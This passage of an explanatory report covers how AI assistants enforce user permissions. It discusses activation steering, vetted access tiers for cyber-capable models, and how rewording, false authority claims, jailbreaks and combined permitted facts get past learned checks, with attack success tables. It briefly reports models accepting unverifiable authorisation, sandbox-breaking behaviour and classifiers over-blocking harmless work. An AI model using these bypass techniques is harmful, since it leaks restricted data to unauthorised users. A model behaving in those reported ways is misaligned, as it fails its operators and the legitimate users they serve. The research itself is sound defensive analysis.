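Klisura and colleagues don't publish a matching rate of wrongful refusals, and it isn't safe to calculate one from their other figures because those figures conflict. With the longest policies, the verifier has a recall of 0.974 for refusals, so it should have wrongly granted only 2.6% of the forbidden requests, but the table lists 33%. At least one of these figures must not match its stated definition. This also makes the weaker verifiers, which have high recall and a precision of about 0.5, hard to interpret. They could be refusing almost everyone or letting almost everyone in, depending on whether the scores count refusals or grants. Klisura and colleagues say that these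 verifiers refuse too often.

Smaller models sometimes made both mistakes in one reply. Mistral would write "Access Denied" and then the forbidden query. A query can reveal the names of hidden tables and columns, even though it doesn't contain the data itself.

### Models from 2026

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 600 questions about whether a user may do something to a folder. The questions come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as an explicit denial or a role that inherits permissions from another, so the right answer is yes for one and no for the other. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

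GLM-5.3, a general chat model, got 69% of the pairs right on its lowest reasoning setting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only 13% with reasoning turned off, probably because it often gave both questions in a pair the same answer. Specialised decision models, which only choose between fixed options, ranged from 21% to 85% in the published selection. The best was from StartLux, the company that created the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful.

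More reasoning may help. On a sample of questions covering all 13 kinds of task in the benchmark, GLM-5.3's score rose from 82% to 94% when it reasoned for longer. But on the folder questions, the version of StartLux's model that stops to reason when its confidence is low scored slightly lower than the version that doesn't (80% against 85%). The test didn't include the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

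These results are clearly better than those on OrgAccess, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. They are still not good enough for the pay policy, since even the best model made a mistake in 15% of the pairs. A model that makes the right decision must also follow it while writing the reply.

### Steering towards an anchor

A company can change a model's activations while the model generates an answer, instead of relying on it to follow a written rule. At every layer, the activations represent each token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). We can think of this list as a point in space, and steering moves the point before the next layer uses it.

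Zhang and colleagues gave three open models the same questions under different permissions and recorded the activations at the last token of each question. In the middle layers, the points formed a separate cluster for each permission, although no set of flat boundaries could separate the clusters perfectly. Their method, Activation-Space Anchored Access Control, uses these clusters as follows:

1. Find the layers where the clusters are clearest (layers 11 to 13 in Llama 3 8B).
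2. For each permission, average the activations over a small set of labelled questions. The average is the permission's anchor, and the anchors together form the anchor bank.
3. When a user asks something, measure how far the activations are from the anchor for that user's permission.
4. If the distance is small, let the model answer normally. If it is very large, refuse. In between, steer the activations.

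At each chosen layer, the steering step changes the activation $h$ to

$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\,(c_p - h) - \beta \sum_{j} (c_j - h)$$

where $c_p$ is the anchor of the user's permission and the sum runs over the anchors $c_j$ of the permissions that the user lacks. The first term pulls the activation towards the permitted anchor and the second pushes it away from the forbidden ones. By default, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.02$.

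A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Put the human resources anchor at 0, the finance anchor at 10 and the activation for a question from someone in human resources at 6. The new position is

$$6 + 0.6 \times (0 - 6) - 0.02 \times (10 - 6) = 2.32$$

The pull accounts for almost all of the movement. It also shrinks every difference between this question and the average human resources question, including differences unrelated to permissions, so a strong pull can make the answer less relevant.

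The formula has only one permitted anchor. Ana, Ben and Chao each have several permissions, so the company would need an anchor for each combination of permissions they hold. Zhang and colleagues list legitimate overlaps between permissions as one of the cases where the method may work poorly.

### Does the steering help?

They tested the method on 11,000 synthetic questions, each with different reference answers for five departments. This suits the problem well, because the right response is often a different answer instead of a refusal, as when all three employees ask about engineers' pay. The violation score below is a normalised count of terms that the user's department shouldn't receive, so lower is better. Satisfaction measures whether the reply does what the user is entitled to ask for:

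| | Violations: rules in prompt | Violations: steering | Satisfaction: rules in prompt | Satisfaction: steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.761 | 0.783 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.812 | 0.752 |

Only Gemma was clearly less useful with steering than with written rules. Steering also made responses 10% to 25% slower than they were with no access rules. Users who pretended to have another role succeeded about 9% of the time with steering, compared with about 29% with written rules.

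Zhang and colleagues report a reduction in violations of up to 86.5%, but this is small in absolute terms because the scores were only 0.025 to 0.047 with no access rules at all. They didn't train the models on confidential records and don't describe putting any in the prompt, so a violation may often mean only that the model used another department's vocabulary.

A separate set of runs also gives reason to doubt that the steering causes the reduction. The violation score was 0.013 both with no pull and with the default pull, and 0.020 both with and without the push. Zhang and colleagues didn't report a run with both turned off. The refusals in step 4 may cause most of the reduction.

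### Training the intervention

*Permit*, by largely the same researchers, followed in May 2026 and tests a situation closer to a real leak, in which the model receives a complete medical record and has to leave out whatever the user may not see. The data covers four roles, including medical staff and accountants, with four levels of permission each.

The researchers first measured how much the activations move when they add a description of the user's permissions to the prompt. Most of this movement is in a few directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17 of the 4,096 dimensions account for 80% of it, although covering 95% takes 220. *Permit* therefore intervenes in only 32 directions, at a single layer:

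$$h' = h + \alpha\,R^{\top}\big(W_k R h + b_k - R h\big)$$

The matrix $R$ reduces the activation to 32 numbers. $W_k$ and $b_k$ then transform these numbers for permission $k$, and $R^{\top}$ converts the change back to the full space. The strength $\alpha$ is 0.5. (A second version multiplies each of the 32 numbers by a factor between 0 and 1, which did worse overall.)

Zhang and colleagues' earlier method computes its anchors by averaging, without fine-tuning. *Permit* trains $R$, $W_k$ and $b_k$ on examples of correct answers while the rest of the model stays fixed. The matrix $R$ is the same for everyone, so each new permission adds only $32^2 + 32 = 1{,}056$ numbers. Each new permission also needs training examples, and the experiment had about 3,000 questions and answers for each permission level. A training run took about two hours on one graphics processor.

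The table shows how well the answers preserve the permitted facts (F1) and how often they leak a forbidden one. ControlNet is an earlier steering method that moves the model towards refusing:

| | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 | Llama 3.1 8B: leakage | Qwen2.5 7B: F1 | Qwen2.5 7B: leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 0.853 | 96.8% | 0.773 | 97.0% |
| Rules in prompt | 0.832 | 9.0% | 0.538 | 42.2% |
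| ControlNet | 0.616 | 1.0% | 0.617 | 17.7% |
| *Permit* | 0.828 | 0.0% | 0.804 | 2.5% |

On Llama, this small intervention removes the leaks that remain under written rules and barely reduces useful answers. ControlNet also prevents most leaks on Llama, but it suppresses a lot of permitted information too.

However, the leakage rate probably misses some leaks. It counts a reply as a leak only if its text matches a forbidden field, so "in her mid-thirties" wouldn't count as disclosing that a patient is 35. Some users also get less information than they should. In the researchers' example, someone with the highest permission level asks for several details, including the patient's ID number, and the reply leaves the number out.

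Records like these have separate fields for name, age and address, so the company could delete the forbidden fields before giving the record to the model, which then couldn't leak them. Steering would be more useful for a doctor's letter or meeting notes, where permitted and forbidden facts are in the same sentence and software can't easily separate them.

### Separate clusters are not a guarantee

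Leaving the main weights unchanged has the same practical advantages as using adapters, since everyone can share one model and the company can switch the intervention for each request. A mistake in one user's settings also doesn't damage the model for everyone else. But the restricted knowledge is still in the weights or the input, so both methods are learned enforcement, like Chain-of-Authorization.

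The clusters mainly reflect which permission the prompt describes, since prompts with different words produce different activations. The software already has a record of who is asking. It still has to determine whether the answer will stay within that person's permissions, and two answers can start from almost the same activations but differ in one forbidden figure. Suppose Ben asks for a summary of the budget that explains what it means for engineers' pay. The activations for his prompt could be close to those for an ordinary budget question, in which case Zhang and colleagues' method wouldn't steer them at all.

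A perfect test score doesn't rule this out. Each permission level in the *Permit* experiment has about 300 test questions. If the true leakage rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no leaks in 300 independent tests:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

That calculation also assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions, but an attacker will look for ones that don't. DOMBA's bound has weaknesses, but it holds for any text an attacker writes. Neither steering method has a comparable proof connecting an activation's position to what the model will write. *Permit* states that it offers no formal guarantee and recommends using the method on top of existing access controls, which seems right.

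## How do AI companies give vetted users access that the public does not have?

AI companies already offer one model with different safeguards to different people. The main programmes concern computer security, because finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in. The public gets a version that blocks the riskier requests, and people whose identity and work the company has checked get a version that blocks fewer of them. SudoLM's secret key for medical questions was a research version of the same idea.

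### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells its most capable model as Claude Fable to everyone and as Claude Mythos to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, released in September, the two share "identical model weights". Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single underlying model.

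The difference therefore can't be in the weights. It comes from classifiers, separate programs that examine requests. Roughly, a request goes through these steps:

1. Software looks up which safeguards apply to the account.
2. Classifiers judge whether the request concerns a restricted subject.
3. If it doesn't, Fable answers. If it does, the software passes the request to a less capable Opus model and tells the user.

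The software first uses deterministic rules to look up the user's exact permissions, and then a trained classifier estimates which permissions the request requires.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone may use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points), writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for flaws, and research and development in the life sciences all go to an Opus model.

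When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic said that the safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). This is an average over all users, most of whom probably never ask about hacking, so the rate for a penetration tester must be far higher. Anthropic then reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions with Fable 5.1. For Fable 5.2, it reported another drop of about 60%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the two figures are comparable, 100 blocks in June would have become about 16 by November:

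$$100 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 16$$

Part of the first drop came from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities, so the classifiers aren't necessarily six times as accurate.

### Astra and Daybreak

GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, is the first model OpenAI has rated as a critical cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the general version refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks". This version will review code for security problems, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* lists exploit creation among the tasks it blocks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a plan to give the advanced features first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through the company's Daybreak programme.

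TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes Daybreak's two levels as they stood before Astra's release. Daybreak Blue offers the same general models that the public gets, but with safeguards adapted to authorised defensive work. Daybreak Red offers a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses less often. OpenAI built it by training the general model GPT-5.6 Sol further on tasks such as developing exploits. A benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November, includes a "GPT-6 Cyber", which suggests that GPT-5.6-Cyber now has a successor.

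OpenAI enforces the public limits by training the model to refuse, running classifiers (some of which read the model's activations) and looking for misuse afterwards. In its tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and later checks would have to catch the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse.

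The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. *Path to Astra* doesn't explain how OpenAI identifies these accounts, how it makes the model behave differently for them, or how Blue users get past refusals trained into the model. Software could add an instruction to the prompt or load different weights. The choice matters because models often fail to follow permissions in a prompt.

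### Hacking skills and pay policies

Both companies restrict subjects and abilities, whereas an employer usually wants to restrict its own documents. These methods would protect an employer's pay policy poorly. Building an exploit takes many steps, even for an agent working alone, so monitoring has a chance to stop it partway, but Ben needs only one answer to learn that engineers will get 4%.

The employer can also keep the pay policy out of the weights, but an AI company can't easily keep hacking skill out, because much of that skill is ordinary programming, which its customers pay for.

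### Who qualifies

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. This is how Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, describes them:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
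| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals need government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and Red Team applicants must prove it. An established testing firm can cite a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm can instead show a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government.

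Approval covers only cybersecurity. The biology safeguards still apply to an approved penetration tester, and Anthropic relaxes those through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Some acts, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, are prohibited in every tier.

OpenAI checks identity too. Under its earlier Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, individuals verified themselves online and businesses applied through their OpenAI representative, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. Users who completed stronger authentication could access more capable tiers.

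None of this establishes who owns the system a tester attacks. An approved tester who uses Claude against a competitor's network has valid permission for penetration testing but not for that network, which is a case of mismatched authorisation. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. This confirmation is a promise, and the help page doesn't mention a technical check on targets. The model may not catch unauthorised tests either, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. OpenAI says that the security firms in its partner scheme may have to work within defined testing scopes, which would address the problem more directly.

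### Monitoring and withdrawal

Anthropic approves an organisation, and an administrator then assigns access to specific workspaces or roles. Adding or removing a colleague doesn't require a new application or retraining the model. In Claude Console, the interface for developers, an organisation that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

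By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and responses for 30 days to look for misuse, though some customers are exempt. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring continues, but the customer does any human review by default. This is better for privacy, but if a customer's staff misuse the model, their employer reviews it.

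Anthropic can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The help page doesn't describe an appeal to anyone else or include the number of applicants Anthropic rejects.

Vetted users can also lose access because of a weakness in the public safeguards. In June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable to both vetted users and the public after a jailbreak got past those safeguards and led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". When public and vetted users share the same weights, anyone who gets past the classifiers reaches the same model as the vetted users.

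### Using Mythos without prompting it

Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, runs on Mythos and is open to any Claude Enterprise customer, including those outside the verification programme. Users can't direct the model freely. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, they get only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a patch, and a request to carry out an attack fails.

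Anthropic lets staff at approved firms use Claude on a client's behalf if they review the results first and the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Products that let customers prompt the model freely aren't yet eligible. OpenAI likewise gives access to its partners but not to their customers.

Narrowing the product seems safer than relying on a classifier to judge every possible request, because the user has far fewer ways to ask for something harmful. The remaining risk is that someone scans another organisation's code and exploits what the scan finds. But Anthropic already lets the public search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable, so the product adds little risk of a new kind.

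### The case for tiers

Without tiers of access, a company would have to refuse security professionals or help attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models by August. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked while using Claude, applying to the verification programme and getting approval a few days later. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests out of caution.

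The restricted models also seem useful to defenders. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as Mythos 5.1 on vulnerability discovery metrics in scans of Firefox. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, so this isn't an independent test, but it suggests how much defenders could lose if nobody had access.

### Stolen accounts and weak safeguards

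Anyone who takes over an approved account gets its permissions, because the software checks the account, not the person. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and makes customers replace API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant authentication and ban long-lived keys. Red Team organisations must also run background checks and control the devices their staff use. These rules should make theft harder, but they do less to stop an approved employee from running a request for a friend, which only monitoring is likely to catch.

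The public safeguards clearly stop some attacks, but people can reword a request in endless ways, so the public version may still help an attacker. Anthropic said in June that over 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, but the jailbreak behind the export controls came to light within weeks. A critic quoted by Cyber Daily goes further, arguing that the safeguards don't stop even lazy attackers, who have had equivalent tools for months. If that were true, access tiers would mostly inconvenience defenders.

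### Who gets in and who decides

The objection that access is unequal is harder to answer. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's original invitation-only scheme for Mythos, grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in June 2026. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry. In September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) observed that early approvals in the verification programme seemed to favour people with published work and ties to an organisation, which disadvantages competent newcomers.

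Both companies have offered money in response. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and partnerships, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for open-source security. But money doesn't help someone who fails the vetting, and Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token as Fable 5.2. Letting individuals with an ordinary paid plan apply for Defense Access probably helps small defenders more, although individuals still can't apply for Red Team Access.

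The companies also decide who is trustworthy. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security industry, so a firm that is rejected can lose business. Outsiders can't easily check whether the decisions are fair. OpenAI declined to name the first organisations it chose to get Astra's advanced features, Fortune (2026) reported two days before the launch.

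Anthropic at least publishes its criteria, and because the US government is involved, the company isn't the only judge for the top tier. This may not reassure foreign applicants, who then depend on the US government as well. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises the related worry that keeping users' data for safety monitoring could also let governments see it. Publishing approval rates and letting an independent body hear appeals would make the decisions easier to trust without weakening any safeguard.

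## Why can rewording a request change what a user is allowed to learn?

The classifiers that decide which requests Claude Fable may answer have little information besides the words of the request. But a policy such as "nothing about pay" refers to meaning, so it should give the same result under any semantic perturbation, which is a rewording that doesn't change what information the user is asking for.

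To apply the policy, a learned check has to work out from text what kind of information the answer would reveal, who is asking, and whether that person has permission. It learns from examples which words tend to go with which decision. Because it gets the meaning only through the words, it may decide differently on two requests that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

### A score and a cutoff

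Many checks calculate a score and compare it with a cutoff, so a rewording matters if it moves the score across. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how often this happens in six open guard models, which judge whether a piece of text is safe. They paraphrased chatbot answers and tested whether each guard $G$ gave every paraphrase $a_i$ the same verdict as the original answer $a_0$:

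$$label(G(a_i)) = label(G(a_0))$$

In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. With a cutoff of 0.5, it classified the first as safe and the second as unsafe, although both are refusals.

Depending on the guard, between 36% and 75% of the answers it confidently called unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it called safe. Fewer than 1% of the confident "safe" verdicts changed. Changes from unsafe to safe are the dangerous ones for access control because they would let text through. The exact percentages for these changes are less reliable, since round figures like 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few answers were confidently called unsafe.

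Training the guards to score paraphrases alike cut the average rate of changed verdicts to between 7% and 25%. It worked less well on styles that weren't in the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. On those styles, the larger versions of LLaMA Guard and Granite Guardian let fewer unsafe answers through than before but flagged more of the safe answers as unsafe. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. One variant of the training made the guards more consistent partly by pushing them to call everything safe.

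### How much ordinary rewording matters

More recent evidence suggests that ordinary rewording in English often makes little difference. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action. They reworded each user's instruction in six ways, from terse to very polite, and kept everything else the same, including the agent's action. For every general-purpose guard, rewording changed the verdict at most 1.4 percentage points more often than changing only the spacing did.

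Translation had a larger effect. ShieldAgent, a small guard model built for this purpose, changed 12% of its verdicts when the instruction was in Swahili. Results for the leading commercial models changed by about one point at most.

The researchers, who work at the security company Kontext, rejected any rewording that added urgency or a claim of permission, so the test doesn't cover people who lie about who they are. Averages can also hide large failures. Another small guard, TS-Guard, changed about 9% of its verdicts on Turkish instructions overall, but the share of steps it blocked for one request about hotels rose from 12% to 92%.

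The most stable guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the user's request. It could judge the action from the agent's earlier steps, so we can't infer from its stability how well it recognises a disguised question. But the result suggests designing guards to check what the system is about to do instead of how the user asked for it.

### Four different failures

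Wording can affect what Ben learns in four ways, and a different step goes wrong in each:

| | What Ben does | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change of style | Asks for the raise as part of a story | The check doesn't recognise a question about pay |
| False claim | Says that he is asking on behalf of an auditor | The check takes his permission from his message instead of his account |
| Combined answers | Asks several questions that he may ask | Every decision is correct, but together the answers reveal the raise |
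| Paraphrased answer | Asks for help with an ordinary email | The output check looks for "4%" and misses a sentence that implies it |

Strictly speaking, only the first two are semantic perturbations. In the third, Ben splits his question into several, and in the fourth, the assistant does the rewording.

### False claims of authority

The software knows Ben's permissions from his account, so nothing he says about himself should matter. It can matter because the model receives the permission record and Ben's message as one text and has to learn which part to trust. (Documents can contain misleading instructions too, which is a separate problem.)

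Almheiri and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama that had 3 billion parameters and decided whether to grant access. They added false claims of seniority, made-up role labels and commands to ignore the policy to 100 forbidden requests for each dataset. They then trained a second model on similar examples. The models refused this share of the requests:

| | Ordinary training | Training with false claims |
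| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolly, one level below the chief executive | 71% | 98% |
| Dolly, with department managers | 69% | 70% |
| GPT-written, one level below the chief executive | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-written, with department managers | 51% | 83% |
| Average | 70% | 87% |

The extra training helped a lot on two datasets but hardly at all on another. Even afterwards, about one in eight false claims worked.

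The lies may explain only a small part of the failures. In the main experiment, the same type of model refused about 76% of requests from people who had the wrong role but made no false claims. That is six points higher than the refusal rate when people lied, though the gap is only a rough guide because the two tests used different requests. Ordinary paraphrases didn't cause a collapse in accuracy either. The best classifier on the Dolly data decided correctly on 90.8% of reworded training questions and 89.2% of entirely new ones.

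*Permit* includes a similar test in which the user pretends to be an administrator. These are the leakage rates on Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Ordinary requests | False claim of high privilege |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in prompt | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| *Permit*, main version | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| *Permit*, second version | 0.1% | 2.2% |

Every method leaked more when the user lied. ControlNet's answers also included more of the permitted facts (its F1 score rose from 0.616 to 0.718), so the false claim apparently made it withhold less overall. The main version of *Permit* resisted the attacks best, but the researchers wrote them in advance and didn't adapt them to the method. The 9% attack success rate that Zhang and colleagues reported for their earlier steering method is an average over false roles and disguised instructions, so it doesn't show which is harder to resist.

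### Permitted facts that add up

Ben can sometimes work out the raise without any check making a mistake. He already knows from the budget that salaries will grow by 3% overall. Suppose that the budget also says that engineers account for half of all salaries, and a new edition of the handbook says that everyone else will get 2%. If $x$ is the engineers' raise, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}(2\%) = 3\%$$

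so $x$ is 4%. Ben may read both documents, and neither states the figure. The subset rule approves every question he asks, and the assistant could even do the arithmetic for him without loading the pay policy.

Database researchers call this the inference problem, and people who work with classified information call it the mosaic theory. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) mentions a 1951 case in which public sources alone were enough to reproduce most of a classified order of battle (a description of how a military force is organised).

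Deterministic enforcement doesn't help, because Ben is allowed to see everything the software loads. Bhatt and colleagues' rule for shared models doesn't help either, because it allows anything Ben could work out from his own files. The assistant makes working it out easier by finding the relevant facts quickly.

Several assistants can cause the same problem if each has part of the information. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested two defences. In the first, each assistant considers what the user may be trying to find out, which reduced leakage but made the assistants noticeably less useful for harmless requests. In the second, the assistants consult each other before they reply, which balanced leakage and usefulness better. Both defences are also learned enforcement, because they rely on models to notice a pattern. For a known risk, the company would do better to remove the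 salary breakdown from Ben's copy of the budget, or to accept that he can work out the raise.

Ben might instead ask a series of indirect questions about the pay policy itself, such as whether engineers will do better than average. Each answer would draw on a document he is not allowed to read, so the subset rule forbids it. If the assistant answers anyway, the check has failed to detect that the question is about the policy.

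### The same fact in other words

An assistant can also reveal restricted information when nobody asks for it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked them to write about something else. The secret still influenced the writing. Given two possible words, the secret one could be identified from the text up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

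A stronger instruction to avoid anything associated with the word made most models avoid the subject so consistently that the avoidance became a clue. Similarly, an assistant that knows about the 4% raise might write a more cheerful email to engineers than to everyone else, or carefully avoid mentioning money.

A filter that looks for "4%" would miss both, and the guards that Pinneri and Louizos tested were unreliable at judging answers. As with adapters, it is safer to load only what the email's recipient may also read.

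### Testing Chain-of-Authorization

Li and colleagues tested directly whether rewording gets past a learned permission check. They took the 732 test questions from WMDP and rewrote them in eight ways:

- Prefix injection changes the opening or tone of the reply.
- Style injection restricts the reply's vocabulary or grammar.
- Five kinds of persuasion, written by GPT-4o, add things like a false statement, a logical argument or an expert's support.
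- PAIR uses one model to revise the request repeatedly and another to score the results.

They compared Chain-of-Authorization (CoA) with their version of SudoLM, which had to handle more permission labels than the original and may have been poorly trained. For users with the wrong permission, the attack success rates were:

| Mismatched users (%) | SudoLM: Qwen | SudoLM: Llama | SudoLM: Mistral | CoA: Qwen | CoA: Llama | CoA: Mistral |
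| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rewriting | 100.00 | 78.64 | 98.50 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Prefix injection | 100.00 | 79.18 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Style injection | 100.00 | 51.43 | 98.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Misrepresentation | 99.86 | 57.28 | 97.28 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Logical appeal | 100.00 | 72.38 | 98.24 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Authority endorsement | 100.00 | 66.12 | 97.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
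| Expert endorsement | 100.00 | 48.03 | 97.15 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Evidence persuasion | 100.00 | 69.52 | 98.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| PAIR | 6.39 | 0.27 | 12.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For public users, who have no special permission, they were:

| Public users (%) | SudoLM: Qwen | SudoLM: Llama | SudoLM: Mistral | CoA: Qwen | CoA: Llama | CoA: Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
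| No rewriting | 3.67 | 9.25 | 17.82 | 6.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Prefix injection | 3.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Style injection | 99.86 | 7.89 | 66.12 | 9.12 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.00 | 4.90 | 1.77 | 5.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Logical appeal | 0.00 | 3.68 | 0.69 | 5.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Authority endorsement | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.41 | 5.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Expert endorsement | 0.00 | 2.32 | 0.82 | 4.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
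| Evidence persuasion | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.14 | 5.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PAIR | 0.82 | 0.27 | 2.99 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

For SudoLM's public users, style injection raised the success rate from 3.67% to 99.86% on Qwen and from 17.82% to 66.12% on Mistral, but had no such effect on Llama. All five kinds of persuasion instead made SudoLM refuse public users more often on all three models.

For mismatched users, SudoLM failed on 79% to 100% of unmodified requests, so rewording didn't cause those failures. Some rewordings lowered the attack success rate. Prefix injection cut it from 98.50% to 0.95% on Mistral, and PAIR did far worse than the plain question on every model. An automated attack should do at least as well as the question it starts from, so the PAIR figures are probably a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

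Chain-of-Authorization did much better with mismatched users. Its worst result was 0.27%, or two questions out of 732. A wrong label on WMDP gives the user access about half the time, so fewer than 1% of the rewritings can have changed the label. This is a good result, but persuasive rewording was unlikely to change many labels because it doesn't make a biology question look much like a chemistry question.

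Chain-of-Authorization's results are weaker for public users on Qwen, where success rates range from 0.7% to 9.1%. SudoLM refused these users more often in seven of the nine rows. Wording again explains little of this, because Chain-of-Authorization already failed on 6.5% of the original questions and style injection added only about 19 more failures. It's unclear why the model had more trouble with the public label than with a wrong one, although the public case should be easier.

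### A reply without "Sorry"

Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reply doesn't contain the word "Sorry". This is a particular problem for style injection, because a rule about vocabulary could make a model refuse without using that word. The jump to 99.86% may therefore include refusals counted as successes.

A reply can also lack the word "Sorry" without revealing anything. On Qwen, Li and colleagues' version of SudoLM answered only 29% of the WMDP questions correctly for users with the right permission, where guessing would give about 25%. An attack success rate of 100% on that model therefore doesn't mean users obtained restricted knowledge every time. The researchers could have distinguished broken refusals from actual leaks by counting correct answers as well as missing apologies for each rewriting.

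### What a fixed set of rewordings can't show

A test can only measure how often a permission boundary holds for the wordings that somebody wrote down. Suppose that each new wording has a 0.14% chance of getting past the check, about the rate for one question in 732. If Ben tries 500 wordings and the attempts are independent, his chance of succeeding at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0014)^{500} \approx 0.50$$

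Real attempts aren't independent. If each question gets the same result however Ben words it, extra attempts won't help him. If he learns something from each refusal, he may need far fewer than 500. We can't tell from the test results which is more likely.

We also can't easily tell how results from small models carry over to larger ones. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded requests, the leading commercial guards were more stable than the small ones. But in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters didn't leak the secret word, while models with 12 billion or more did. A larger model may recognise a disguised request more reliably and still let a secret influence its writing.

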